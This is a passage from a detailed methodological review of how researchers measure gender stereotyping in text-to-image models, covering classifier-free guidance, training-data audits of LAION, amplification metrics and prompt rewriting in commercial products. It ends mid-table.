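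Matched noise can also give a more precise estimate from the same number of pictures. In the invented example of theft convictions, the crime words raise the share of women in revealing clothing from 10% to 30%. With 100 separate pictures per prompt, the margin of error on that rise is about 11 points. If both prompts instead share 100 seeds, and the 10 seeds that produce revealing clothing without the crime words also produce it with them, the margin falls to about 8 points. Separate samples would need almost twice as many pictures to reach the same precision.

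A difference between images made from the same seed may not be typical, because the same word may have a different effect with other starting noise. The difference also may not be about gender, because replacing "person" with almost any other word changes the numbers that reach the image network and may therefore change the picture. The triplets don't include a control such as "human", which would show how much change to expect from a new word.

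### From the encoder to the picture

Wu and colleagues compared the prompts at three stages: the text encoder's output, the compressed image after the last denoising step, and the finished picture. For the first two they used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

They compared the finished pictures using six measures, some of visual structure and some of content. The table shows one content measure, based on an image network called DINO, for two of the 15 combinations of model and prompt source.

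| Similarity to the gender-neutral version | 1.4, GCC: women | 1.4, GCC: men | 2.1, professions: women | 2.1, professions: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded prompt | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.858 | 0.858 |
| Compressed image | 0.770 | 0.798 | 0.759 | 0.778 |
| Finished picture (DINO) | 0.543 | 0.576 | 0.521 | 0.548 |

For the GCC captions, the neutral prompt is closer to the men's version than to the women's at every stage. Wu and colleagues conclude that gender bias starts in the encoded text and persists through generation. Their results for professions fit this conclusion less well. In model versions 2.0 and 2.1, the encoded neutral prompt is about equally close to both, yet the pictures are still closer to the men's version. The image network may have added that difference, or the encoded prompts may differ in a way that a single similarity score misses.

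The lean towards men is also less consistent than Wu and colleagues say. In their full results, the neutral pictures were slightly closer to the women's version on the CLIP-based measure for both COCO and Flickr30k, in all three models. A lean towards men could also simply reflect who appears in the pictures, if "person" produces more men than women.

Changing "person" to "woman" altered about 43% of the image area in Stable Diffusion 1.4's GCC pictures, compared with about 39% for "man". Wu and colleagues did not measure camera distance or posture, so these figures don't show how the composition changed.

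### Objects that the prompt didn't name

Wu and colleagues used attention, the mechanism that connects words to parts of the picture, to map where each word had the most influence. They also used a detection program to outline the objects in each finished picture. An object counted as "guided" if one word's map covered more than 70% of it, or more than 25% for people. It counted as "explicit" if the prompt named it.

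| | Guided by a word | Not guided |
|---|---|---|
| Named in the prompt | woman, picnic | park |
| Not named | basket, platter, blanket | grass |

A fifth group, "hidden", contains nouns that the program can't find in the picture, such as "daytime".

Objects that the prompt didn't name differed significantly by gender in every set of prompts and every model, whether or not a word in the prompt guided them. Named objects differed significantly only in COCO, which is by far the largest set, so differences too small to detect in the other sets may have been detectable there. In a separate check with one sentence and 1,000 seeds, the unnamed objects again differed by gender.

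The researchers scored each object by dividing its appearances in the men's pictures by its total appearances in the men's and women's pictures. A score of 1 means the object appeared only with men, 0 means only with women, and 0.5 means equally often with both. In Stable Diffusion 2.0's Flickr30k pictures, bow ties scored 1, baseball teams 0.91, children 0.31, meals 0.25 and bikinis 0.01. Children's score means they appeared about 2.2 times as often in the women's pictures as in the men's. Smiles appeared more often with women in some of the sets, as they did in the portrait experiments. With the COCO captions, basements appeared more often with men and dinner parties more often with women.

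Some individual scores are doubtful. "Cocktail dress" scored 1 in the TextCaps pictures, apparently because it appeared only with men, while "dress" scored 0.09. The detection program probably mislabelled some formal menswear. In the GCC pictures, an object needed only five appearances to be listed. If gender made no difference, all five would still appear with the same gender one time in 16, so the score of 1 for "stone building" could be a coincidence.

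Wu and colleagues checked the program on 100 pictures whose prompts contained 346 nouns. People and the program both found 227 of these in the pictures. The program reported only eight that people couldn't see, but it missed many that they could. The check covered only nouns from the prompts, though, and the main finding is about objects the prompts didn't mention.

The researchers advise users who want less gender disparity to name more objects in the prompt. This may work for umbrellas and guitars, but naming clothes widened the gap between women and men in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

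### How guidance can favour typical pictures

Users of open models can set how strongly the prompt steers each denoising step. The usual method comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, who developed it to trade variety for quality. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, and the program combines the two predictions:

e = e₀ + w(e_c − e₀)

Here e₀ is the prediction without the prompt, e_c is the prediction with it, and w is the guidance strength. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at w = 1 the program uses e_c unchanged. Higher values exaggerate the difference the prompt makes. The default w is 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4 for the newer FLUX.2.

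Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, describe an idealised version in which a picture x appears in proportion to

p(x) × p(c | x)^w

where p(x) is how common the picture is without a prompt and p(c | x) is how likely the prompt c is as a description of it. Suppose that people in sweatshirts are 20 times as common as people in handcuffs, but that "convicted" is 10 times as likely to describe a person in handcuffs. (These numbers are invented.) The odds of handcuffs against a sweatshirt are then 10^w / 20. At w = 1 a third of the pictures show handcuffs, at w = 2 five sixths do, and at w = 7.5 practically all do. Real models don't follow the formula exactly, but it shows how a high w can favour details that set a prompt apart, even if most convicted people never look like that. The interaction effect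 D can change with w as well, so researchers should report the setting.

In *Hypernymy Understanding Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models via WordNet Hierarchy* (2023), higher guidance made pictures more accurate but less varied. *PopAlign* (2024) reports less demographic diversity at higher guidance in Stable Diffusion XL.

The most detailed test is in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026). It compared low and high guidance for 25 occupations, each phrased four ways, and counted how often the higher setting increased the share of the gender that holds most of these jobs in the United States.

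| Higher guidance increased the majority's share | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs with mostly men | 75% of cases | 96% of cases |
| Jobs with mostly women | 71% of cases | 40% of cases |

In FLUX.2, guidance usually did not exaggerate the majority in jobs held mostly by women. Kim and colleagues trace this to e₀, the model's prediction without a prompt. This prediction leans towards women, so subtracting it pushes the result towards men. Guidance tended to lower the share of women unless that share started above about 63%. When the researchers shifted e₀ towards men, this threshold moved to 50%, which is good evidence for their explanation.

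Low guidance doesn't remove the skew, however. Rahman and colleagues reused the same starting noise at different guidance strengths in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that lawyers consistently looked masculine and librarians feminine. All these tests measure the gender of the people who appear. It is still unknown whether stronger guidance also makes clothing, posture or framing more stereotyped.

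### Biased embeddings and biased scores

An embedding is the list of numbers that an encoder produces for a text or picture. Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, give a mathematical argument that biased embeddings cause biased pictures. Suppose the embedding of "nurse" is a distance d from that of "female nurse", and that changing the embedding changes the noise prediction by at most L times as much. Over a denoising period of length T, the two prompts' pictures then differ by at most

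L × d × √T

on a scale where 0 means the same mix of pictures and 1 means no overlap. If this number is tiny, and pictures of female and male nurses hardly overlap, "nurse" must produce almost only women.

The proof requires "nurse" and "female nurse" to be nearly identical for the model. In CLIP, the researchers found only that "nurse" is closer to "female nurse" than to "male nurse" (similarities of 0.973 and 0.951), which isn't enough. They acknowledge that the condition is extremely strong, and they don't estimate L for a real model, so the theorem can't show how much of an actual skew comes from the encoder.

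They therefore trained a small model from scratch on 36,000 synthetic pictures of nurses, philosophers and people in general, with equal numbers of women and men in each group. They gave it embeddings that place "nurse" closer to "woman" and "philosopher" closer to "man". Women made up 59.6% of the nurses it generated, 50.4% of the people in general and 44.6% of the philosophers.

These shares come from only 109 pictures of nurses and 130 of philosophers, with margins of error of about nine points, so the philosophers could be evenly split. The 15-point gap between the two jobs is more convincing because it exceeds its margin of about 13 points. But the researchers discarded 61 of the original 170 nurse pictures, some because the gender was unclear, which could have shifted the result.

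Kuchlous and colleagues also show that embeddings can bias evaluations. CLIPScore, a common test of whether a picture fits its prompt, compares the CLIP embeddings of the picture and the prompt. The researchers scored the same photographs of medical workers against "doctor" and "nurse". Photographs of men averaged 0.800 for "doctor" and 0.772 for "nurse", while those of women averaged 0.780 and 0.833. A model that generates only male doctors and female nurses would seem to follow prompts better than a balanced model. Kuchlous and colleagues report that it would score more than 5% higher, but their averages give a difference of about 2.5%. The larger figure matches a comparison with a model that generates only female doctors and male nurses.

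One proposed correction is to score each picture against both "male doctor" and "female doctor" and keep the higher score, which made the results much less dependent on gender. Similar errors could affect the guidance experiments, because Kim's and Rahman's teams both used CLIP to judge the gender of the people in their pictures.

### Newer architectures

In the older models that Wu and colleagues tested, the image network uses the encoded prompt but doesn't alter it. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, text and image information pass through the same layers and change each other.

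*FairFlow* looked for the layers that matter most in FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3. It ran pairs of prompts with the same job and seed but a different gender or race. It then copied one layer's output from one run into the other and measured how closely the new picture resembled the one from the run that supplied the output. Four layers stood out in FLUX.1 and six in Stable Diffusion 3. The measure compares whole pictures, so a layer could rank highly because it carries the pose or background.

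The researchers also tracked the text information for prompts that named a job but no gender. In Stable Diffusion 3, it soon became more similar to the stereotyped version of the prompt than to the opposite version. The researchers think the emerging image influences the text information, which is plausible. But the text information could also change through the model's processing of the text alone, and they would have to block the image's influence to rule that out.

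Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, investigated which parts of a model determine details that the prompt leaves open. They generated images of people without specifying gender, mainly with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and trained simple classifiers to predict the final gender from each layer's activity. Predictions were generally better after self-attention layers, where parts of the image exchange information, than after cross-attention layers, which bring in information from the prompt. The self-attention layers also affect gender. Adjusting a few of them moved the model from roughly a 90–10 split between the genders to 56–44, if the paper's fairness score uses an even split as its target.

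Evidence from other recent models is more limited. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) describes an automated search for prompts that favour one gender without naming it. With FLUX, prompts chosen to favour men produced 68% men, and those chosen to favour women produced only 40% women.

None of these experiments used crime words, but the four-cell comparison would also work inside a model. Researchers could subtract the embedding of "a woman" from that of "a woman convicted of theft", do the same for men, and compare the two changes. If the changes were almost identical but the pictures still showed a large interaction, the interaction would more likely come from the image network.

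Even finding the layer where a stereotype appears doesn't show which training captions or photographs it came from. Kuchlous and colleagues could separate the effect of embeddings from that of training pictures because they made the pictures themselves, but in a public model the encoder and the image network have both learned from skewed material.

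## Audits of training data and the question of base rates

Researchers need a base rate to find out whether a stereotype was already in the training pictures. A base rate is how often a feature occurs in a stated reference population. Three reference populations are easy to confuse, but researchers need each one to answer a different question.

| Reference population | Example for "convicted of theft" | Question it answers |
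|---|---|---|
| Real people | Everyone with a theft conviction | Do the pictures give an accurate impression? |
| Published pictures | Press photographs, stock photographs, film stills | Do they resemble what viewers already see? |
| Captioned training pictures | The pairs of pictures and text the model learned from | Did the model exaggerate its material? |

Base rates in everyday life, published pictures and training data can differ a lot. People convicted of theft wear ordinary clothes on most days, but press photographers are more likely to photograph them outside a court or in custody, so handcuffs may be more common in published pictures than in everyday life. A training set contains only some of the published pictures, and the text beside them may not mention the conviction.

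### Comparing generated workers with real ones

Gupta and Brown compared generated pictures of workers with the first kind of base rate, using US labour figures for 2023. They generated 8,000 pictures, 100 for each of 20 occupations with each of four Stable Diffusion versions. None of their five prompt phrasings mentioned gender. The table gives women's average share, calculated from the gaps they report.

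| Women's share | US workforce | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | SDXL | SD 3 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten jobs classed as male-skewed | 20% | 7% | 4% | 3% | 5% |
| Ten jobs classed as female-skewed | 81% | 40% | 41% | 35% | 55% |

The comparison shows that these pictures greatly underrepresent women in American workplaces, and that the newest model's improvement came from the female-skewed jobs.

Gupta and Brown call the gaps "bias amplification", but they did not examine the training pictures. Women are 48% of US scientists and were 1% to 18% of the generated ones. That comparison cannot show whether the models amplified a bias in their training pictures. If 10% of the scientists in those pictures were women, the models may have reproduced that share fairly closely, but if 40% were, they exaggerated the imbalance.

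"Amplification" is an odd word for the second row. A model that exaggerated the workforce's gender imbalance would show more than 81% women in those jobs, and these models showed about half that. They seem to skew towards men whatever the job.

The workforce figures also have problems. "Cleaner" could mean a janitor (29% women) or a housekeeper (89%), and Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%. The models showed 8% to 20% women, which is below the workforce share for either meaning, but the size of the gap depends on which meaning is used. The prompts also named no country, so American figures may not be the right comparison.

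Official figures are often missing for subjects other than work. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested 3,217 prompts about activities, places, objects and jobs with five newer models, including Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Only about 9% of the people shown playing computer games were women. To interpret that number, the researchers had to turn to studies of gamers, which suggest that the idea that gamers are mostly male is more stereotype than reality. There may be no usable figures on how people dress or hold themselves after a conviction.

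### How wording can look like amplification

In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) compared generated pictures with training pictures. They could do this because Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 were trained on the English part of LAION-5B, a public collection of web pictures and their captions. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 pictures with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of a mechanic", and drew 500 training pictures at random from those whose captions named the job.

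A face detector selected pictures with exactly one face, and CLIP labelled the perceived gender. The researchers dropped any picture where CLIP was less than 90% sure. With G for the percentage of women among the generated pictures and T for the percentage among the training pictures, amplification is

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% in the generated ones, so the gap from an even split grew by 15 points, from 25 to 40. The average increase across jobs and prompts was 12.57 points, excluding jobs where the skew changed direction. For example, a job that went from 55% women in the training pictures to 5% in the generated ones would be left out.

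The researchers then noticed that captions and prompts were written differently. The captions stated the person's gender 59.5% of the time, and more often when that gender was unusual for the job. They identified 68% of the female mechanics as women but only 30% of the male mechanics as men.

A prompt like "a mechanic" resembles the training captions that don't mention gender. Suppose that 20% of all mechanics in the training pictures were women (an invented figure). Excluding pictures whose captions contain gender words would remove 68% of the women and 30% of the men, leaving a group that is only about 10% female. If a model reproduced that group exactly when prompted with "a mechanic", about 10% of its mechanics would be women. A researcher who compared this with the 20% would wrongly conclude that the model had exaggerated the gender imbalance.

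Captions differ from prompts in other ways. For example, some captions containing "president" referred to presidents of companies and a basketball club, while the prompt produced images of heads of state. The researchers therefore used a language model to find the 500 captions for each job that were most similar to the prompt. Finally, they used the training captions themselves as prompts.

| Comparison (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | Average amplification |
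|---|---|
| Random captions that name the job | 12.57 points |
| Random captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Most similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |
| Training captions without gender words used as prompts | 2.05 |

Matching the wording removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification. The figure of 0.68 understates the amplification because many of those captions state the gender, which the model matched 98.41% of the time. The 2.05 points are a better estimate of what the model adds when the wording is identical and the gender is unspecified.

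After matching, the gap was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of", which is compatible with zero, but 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of". Seshadri and colleagues suspect that the remaining gap comes from differences in wording that their matching missed. The text encoder, CLIP, could also be responsible, but they couldn't test this because OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data.

Smith and colleagues give engineers as their example of amplification, because women made up 25% of engineers in the training data but 10% in the generated images. However, women were also 10% of the engineers whose training captions had no gender words, so the amplification for that job disappears when the output is compared with only those images.

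The matching explains the amplification but doesn't make it harmless for users, who do write short prompts and get fewer female engineers than the training set contains. On this view, the harm comes from the mismatch between captions and prompts, which developers can fix without changing the pictures. Seshadri and colleagues accept that few users write prompts like captions, and suggest that developers rewrite training captions to resemble real prompts.

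### Crime words in a training set

The largest audit for crime words is *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* by Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025). LAION-400M is an earlier and smaller collection from the same project. The researchers used a detector to find 276.8 million people in it and discarded figures too small to judge. Classifiers then labelled the perceived gender and race or ethnicity of the remaining 199.9 million. In a check of 648 pictures, the gender classifier never confused women with men, though it sometimes assigned a gender where people chose "unclear". For race, agreement between the classifier and people was only moderate, about the same as agreement among the people themselves.

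They then selected the pictures whose captions contained any of 63 crime words, including "felon", "inmate" and "conviction". Compared with their usual share of the collection, the representation of these groups changed as follows:

| Group | Change in pictures with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| People perceived as Middle Eastern | +206% |
| People perceived as Black | +51% |
| People perceived as White | −22% |
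| People perceived as East Asian | −22% |

Men were about 55% of the people with a clear gender label. If that is the baseline, a 57% increase brings men to roughly 85% and women to about 15%. The data is therefore an obvious possible source of the scarcity of women among generated felons and inmates. Stable Diffusion XL showed even fewer women (2% to 5%), but this doesn't prove that the model amplified the imbalance, because the words and the training data both differ.

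Some of the 63 words are poor indicators of crime. "Battery" would also match captions about people holding phone batteries, and "acquittal" refers to someone being cleared. Captions describe the whole picture, so the person shown in an image captioned with the word "murderer" may be a detective, a victim's relative or an actor. The figures therefore show who appears in images with crime words in their captions, which is what a model learns from, but not whom the captions describe as criminals.

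Girrbach and colleagues also tested how well such associations predict what a model generates. They took thousands of words for people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and kept those that occurred at least 100 times in the captions. For each word, they compared women's share of the training pictures with their share of 100 pictures generated by Stable Diffusion. In a linear fit, women's share of the training pictures accounted for 64% of the variation (R²) in their share of the generated pictures for version 1.1 and 63% for version 1.4.

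A high R² shows that the data determine which words lean towards men, but the slope of the line is needed to tell whether the model leans further. If a model doubled every skew in its data, turning 5 points into 10 and 20 into 40, the line would fit perfectly and R² would be 1. The 64% figure therefore does not mean that 64% of each stereotype is inherited and the rest is added by the model. The other 36% may include amplification, but it also includes indirect associations, curved relationships and the difference between LAION-400M and the larger collection that these models learned from.

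### Sexual content near words for women

Audits of sexual content began with *Multimodal datasets* (2021), in which Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe typed ordinary words into a search tool for LAION-400M and found that terms such as "Latina", "aunty" and "big" returned pictures from pornographic websites. Because the search tool might have been at fault, they also looked for sexual terms in the captions and web addresses. They found such terms for 34.1% of the pictures captioned with "Desi" (a word for South Asians), 28.2% of those with "Latina" and 16.4% of those with "Nun".

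These percentages are probably too high. The list of sexual terms included "hot" and "adult", and if the search matched parts of words, "hot" would also have caught every address containing "photo". Of the 10,658 hits for "Latina", the collection's own automatic flag rated 918 as sexual, 5,724 as unsure and 4,013 as unlikely. The flag may be unreliable, as Birhane and colleagues infer, but false matches in their word search would produce the same disagreement. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) cites a lower figure from Bloomberg, which found explicit terms in 20% of the "Latina" captions in Stable Diffusion's training data.

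The evidence linking these captions to generated pictures is suggestive. In Ghosh and Caliskan's experiment, Stable Diffusion 2.1 sexualised women from Latin American countries far more than British women, as one would expect from the captions. But "Desi" had a higher share of sexual terms than "Latina" in the audit, while images of women from India scored lower for sexualisation than those of women from Colombia or Mexico. The audit also gives no percentages for comparable words for men, so it supplies at most two of the four numbers needed to calculate an interaction.

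### Subtracting the interaction in the data

Seshadri and colleagues compared who appears. The same approach can work for how people appear, by computing the interaction D twice, once in generated pictures and once in matched training pictures. The excess is

E = D(model) − D(data)

In the invented example, the model's D for revealing clothing was 16 points. Suppose an auditor finds matching training pictures with these shares, also invented:

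| Share with revealing clothing | Training pictures | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Women, no added words | 12% | 10% |
| Women, "convicted of theft" | 26% | 30% |
| Men, no added words | 3% | 2% |
| Men, "convicted of theft" | 5% | 6% |

The interaction in the training data is (26 − 12) − (5 − 3) = 12 points. The model's interaction is 16 points, so the excess is 16 − 12 = 4 points, and three quarters of the model's interaction was already in the training data.

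An excess of 4 points is well within sampling error. E combines the sampling errors of eight shares, so with 100 pictures for each share, its margin of error is 17 points. Detecting a true excess of 4 points 80% of the time would take about 3,700 pictures in each of the eight groups.

The choice of scale matters here too. In the data, the conviction multiplies the women's rate by 2.2 and the men's by 1.7, so the ratio between the two is 1.3, compared with 1 in the generated pictures. The model therefore shows a larger interaction than its data in percentage points but a smaller one in ratios. An auditor who reported only one of these measures could conclude that the model amplifies the interaction or that it does not, depending on the measure chosen.

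Even a reliable 4-point difference between training data and output might come from the classifier. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on labelled images of faces and clothes, without any text, so that they could compare the training images directly with the generated ones, using the same classifier on both. The share of images with a clear-cut clothing feature, such as denim or stripes, changed by 0.98 points on average. For graded features, such as tight, sleeveless or V-necked clothes, it changed by 4.73 points.

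The difference comes from how many pictures score near the classifier's threshold. Many more garments are borderline tight than borderline denim, so a slight drift in the pictures changes more of the tightness labels. If scores follow a bell curve, a drift of a tenth of a standard deviation moves 4% of the pictures across a threshold at the mean, but only 0.6% across a threshold two standard deviations from it.

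"Revealing" is a matter of degree, and any drift only partly cancels out of D because the groups start at different distances from the cutoff. If a model made everyone's clothes 0.3 standard deviations more revealing, an interaction of 12 points in the data would become about 14 in the output. Half of the excess would then have nothing to do with gender or crime. Reporting the average score alongside the share above the cutoff would help to show this.

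### Which captions count as a match

Our prompts name the gender, so the main mismatch that Seshadri and colleagues found is less of a problem. But captions may mention clothing when it is unusual, just as they mention a mechanic's gender when she is a woman. Suppose half the pictures with revealing clothes have captions that mention the clothes. An auditor could reasonably exclude those captions because the prompts don't mention clothes. The share for convicted women would then fall from 26% to 15%, the interaction in the data would fall from 12 points to 7.5, and the excess would rise from 4 points to 8.5. Matching captions to prompts, which reduced the apparent amplification of gender in the earlier study, would therefore increase the apparent amplification here.

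Captions about convicted women are probably scarce too. A newspaper caption usually names the person instead of saying "a woman convicted of theft", so a search for similar wording would tend to find stock photographs. Seshadri and colleagues' audit found this pattern with teachers. Randomly chosen captions named particular people, such as a percussion teacher, while the closest matches resembled "Portrait of a smiling teacher in a classroom."

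If an auditor found only 200 suitable pictures of convicted women, the margin of error on E could not fall below about 6 points, however many pictures the model generated. Pooling several crimes would help, but it would mix fraudsters with robbers. Girrbach and colleagues had the same difficulty with race. Their results on how data affect models were inconclusive because too few words appeared with people who weren't White.

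Duplicate images make audit samples look larger than they are. Nearly 30% of the English-language dataset LAION-2B-en, or 700 million image-text pairs, consists of duplicates, according to *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023). A notorious mugshot might appear hundreds of times. If the developer trained on every copy, an auditor should count them all when estimating what the model learned. The auditor should still calculate the margin of error from the number of distinct pictures.

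Girrbach and colleagues used a language model to describe each of the 199.9 million people in a few sentences, often including clothes, expression and surroundings. To examine clothes and posture, an auditor could search these descriptions for women and men in pictures whose captions mention a conviction. But the model may mention women's clothes more readily than men's. It would be safer to use the descriptions only to find candidate pictures, and then have the same coders assess both training and generated pictures without telling them which are which.

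### Filters and secret data

Developers rarely train on everything they collect. The makers of LAION-400M used CLIP to discard pictures that didn't seem to fit their captions, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 had extra training on pictures selected for quality. Like the exclusion of captions above, each step can change the base rate. A safety filter that removed half the pictures with revealing clothes would reduce their share from 26% to 15%. An auditor has to count the pictures left after filtering, because the model wasn't trained on the rest.

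Filters can also treat women and men differently. A developer who used the detector with the largest gender gap in Leu and colleagues' tests would lose many ordinary pictures of women at work or playing sport, but few of men. *SoUnD Framework* (2023), which examined sexual content near words for queer identities in LAION-400M, suggests tagging sexual text instead of deleting it, so that a model can still recognise such material but produce it less readily.

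These audits require access to the training data, and even public datasets lose pictures over time. LAION distributes web addresses rather than pictures, and about a tenth of the pictures in LAION-400M were no longer available when Girrbach and colleagues downloaded it in September 2022. When the developers of a commercial model keep its training set secret, outsiders can measure D but not E.

Image search results are an unreliable substitute for training data. A researcher could search for "convicted woman" and "convicted man" and count the kinds of clothing shown, but search companies rank pictures for their own purposes and hide some of them, and outsiders do not know how the results relate to the pictures a model was trained on. In the experiment by Ulloa and colleagues, the same added word changed the gap between women and men in opposite directions on different search engines. An auditor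 who relied on search results could therefore conclude that the same model amplified or reduced the bias in its training data, depending on the search engine. Search results should be reported as evidence about published pictures, the second of the three populations.

### What training pictures can't explain

Besides training generators on captioned pictures, developers use reward models, which are programs that score pictures for quality, often after learning from people's choices between pairs. Developers use the scores to adjust a generator or to pick the best of several pictures. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested how pictures change when they are optimized for these scores. They left the generator unchanged and repeatedly adjusted the random noise that a picture starts from to raise the picture's score.

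The prompts described people by race and gender in everyday situations, such as holding a cellphone. Optimising for PickScore, a reward model trained on the choices of anonymous users of a web app, raised the share of pictures that a detector classed as unsafe for work by 19 points for women and 7 for men. The 12-point difference is an interaction between gender and optimisation, which here takes the place of the added word. The detector may be more likely to flag women, but the amount of bare skin also rose 2.3 times as much in pictures of women as in pictures of men.

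The generator's training pictures were the same before and after, so an audit of captions would not detect this change. It is less clear how much the change matters in products, because Abdel Magid and colleagues optimised each picture separately, and training a model with the same scores could have a weaker or stronger effect.

Generation settings also affect the gender balance of the images. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for portraits of a lawyer and varied the number of denoising steps. The share of men rose with the number of steps, from 94.9% to 98.7%. In small models trained on data with a known skew, the same model's output was less skewed than the data at some settings and more skewed at others. E therefore describes a model at particular settings, and an audit of a product should use the product's own.

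### Whether inheritance is an excuse

If a careful audit found that a model's images were no more stereotyped than its training data, the developer might say that the model only reflects the pictures people publish. Seshadri and colleagues, whose results would support that defence, add that "even such bias preservation may be undesirable". The user sees the same picture whether the stereotype came from the training data or the model added it. The developer also chose which data to collect and how to filter it, and Birhane and colleagues criticise the belief that a large enough data set makes careful selection unnecessary.

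Separating inheritance from amplification is still useful because, as Roos and colleagues point out, the distinction determines whether to intervene in the selection of training data or in training and generation. Cleaning the data, for example, won't remove a skew that a reward model added. A developer accused of amplification can also fairly ask for evidence of it, which a comparison with the workforce doesn't provide.

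Developers can also argue that correcting an inherited pattern means choosing a target, and that people disagree about the right one. This is a real difficulty for pictures of engineers, since the workforce share and an equal split are both defensible. The argument is much weaker for the clothes of people convicted of theft, because nothing in the prompt implies that a conviction should change a woman's clothes more than a man's. A reliable D of 16 points would be worth correcting whatever its origin. If larger samples confirmed that 12 of those points were in the training pictures, the developer should start with those pictures.

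## Observation of products in use and experiments on viewers

In many commercial products, a language model rewrites the prompt before it reaches the image generator and can add clothing, a pose, an age or an ethnicity. A stereotype in the picture may therefore come from either model. Ferreira (2025), in *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o*, argues that a language model's associations between words carry over into the pictures this way.

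Developers' documentation shows how much a rewriter can add. In OpenAI's example, the user asks for a cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter and adds that both animals are "cute and friendly". In Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, a guide for users of the Imagen models, the user asks for a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat. One rewritten prompt adds a tailored tuxedo and a bow tie, and another adds a black suit and a "proud posture". Both describe menswear, although the user didn't give the raccoon a gender (the top hat may have suggested one).

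These two prompts came from a single request for two pictures, so researchers need to save the rewritten text for every picture. Google Cloud returns this text only if the original prompt has fewer than 30 words, as "a woman convicted of theft" does.

The guide lists three Imagen 4 models and one Imagen 3 model that rewrite prompts by default. Developers can turn the rewriter off, so a researcher could run the four-cell comparison with it on and with it off. If the interaction effect D were 16 points with rewriting and 6 without (invented figures), rewriting would account for 10 of the 16 points. OpenAI lets developers send prompts to an image model directly or through a language model, which allows a similar comparison. But the image model may still process the text in ways that outsiders can't see.

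### Comparing rewritten prompts with pictures

Spennemann (2025), in *Prompt fidelity of ChatGPT4o / Dall-E3 text-to-image visualisations*, examined 200 pictures of women in creative and cultural jobs and 230 pictures of museum curators. ChatGPT-4o turned a request for a "typical" worker in a suitable interior into a prompt, and DALL·E 3 made the picture from that prompt. Spennemann could read the prompts and so check which details each model supplied.

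| Detail | Women: prompts that specified it | Wrong in the picture | Curators: prompts that specified it | Wrong in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 101 of 200 | 9% | 107 of 230 | 38% |
| Glasses | 83 | 4% | 89 | 4% |
| Age | 16 | 50% | 58 | 34% |

Across all the details that Spennemann checked, including name tags and clipboards, DALL·E 3 got 15.6% of 710 specifications wrong.

The gap in clothing errors probably has more to do with scoring than with gender. Spennemann counted 36 pictures of women as correct although they included items the prompt hadn't mentioned. Counting those as wrong would raise the women's error rate from 9% to 45%. The age results also depend on scoring. Only 9 of the 58 curators whom the prompt called middle-aged looked 40 or older, and the published error rate of 34% comes from counting an apparent age of 30 to 40 as correct.

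The same data can show where a feature came from. The share of pictures with a feature is

p = m × f + (1 − m) × u

where m is the share of rewritten prompts that mention it, f is the share of those prompts that DALL·E 3 followed, and u is how often the feature appears when the prompt doesn't mention it. For women's glasses, m is 83/200, f is 80/83 and u is 12/117, so p is 40% + 6% = 46%. Most of the glasses therefore trace back to ChatGPT-4o.

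The image model added almost all of the dresses. Of the 21 women who wore one, 20 came from prompts that didn't mention clothes, and ChatGPT-4o had asked for a dress only once. The image model was also mostly responsible for how young the women looked. ChatGPT-4o gave no age in 184 prompts, and 168 of the resulting women looked 20 to 30. These ages are rough, since ChatGPT-4o also estimated them from the pictures.

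In a study of convictions, any of the three quantities could differ by gender. A rewriter might mention tired eyes more often for convicted women than for convicted men, or the image model might follow the same instruction more often for one gender. Spennemann's data can't test for these differences, because one set contains only women and the requests for the other didn't specify gender. OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT in March 2025, so the method is now more useful than the percentages.

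### What counter-prompts change

Users who dislike a picture can try to correct it with a more specific prompt. In *Pixels of Prejudice*, Elhosary (2025) tested this with DALL·E 3 in August 2024, using 300 prompts on seven news topics, including poverty, migration and terrorism. Of these, 35 were neutral, 35 suggested a particular slant, and 230 were "counter-prompts", written in response to stereotypes in earlier pictures. Each prompt produced four pictures, 1,200 in total.

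When the prompt left gender open, 74.6% of the pictures showed men. The four pictures from each prompt were nearly identical, so the 1,200 pictures hold roughly as much information as 300 independent ones. Dividing the reported chi-square statistic of 203 by four gives about 51, still far above the 11 needed for significance at the 0.1% level. But most of the prompts were written in reaction to earlier results, so the percentages don't show what ordinary users would see.

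Some unrequested details concerned what women were doing. For "refugee women fleeing in a small boat", DALL·E 3 showed the women sitting passively while men rowed. In pictures about terrorism and the Gaza war, men appeared as soldiers, aggressors and protectors, and women as refugees, hostages or distressed civilians. Elhosary did not count these roles by gender.

The longest published chain of corrections starts with "poor", a status word.

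| Prompt | Pictures |
|---|---|
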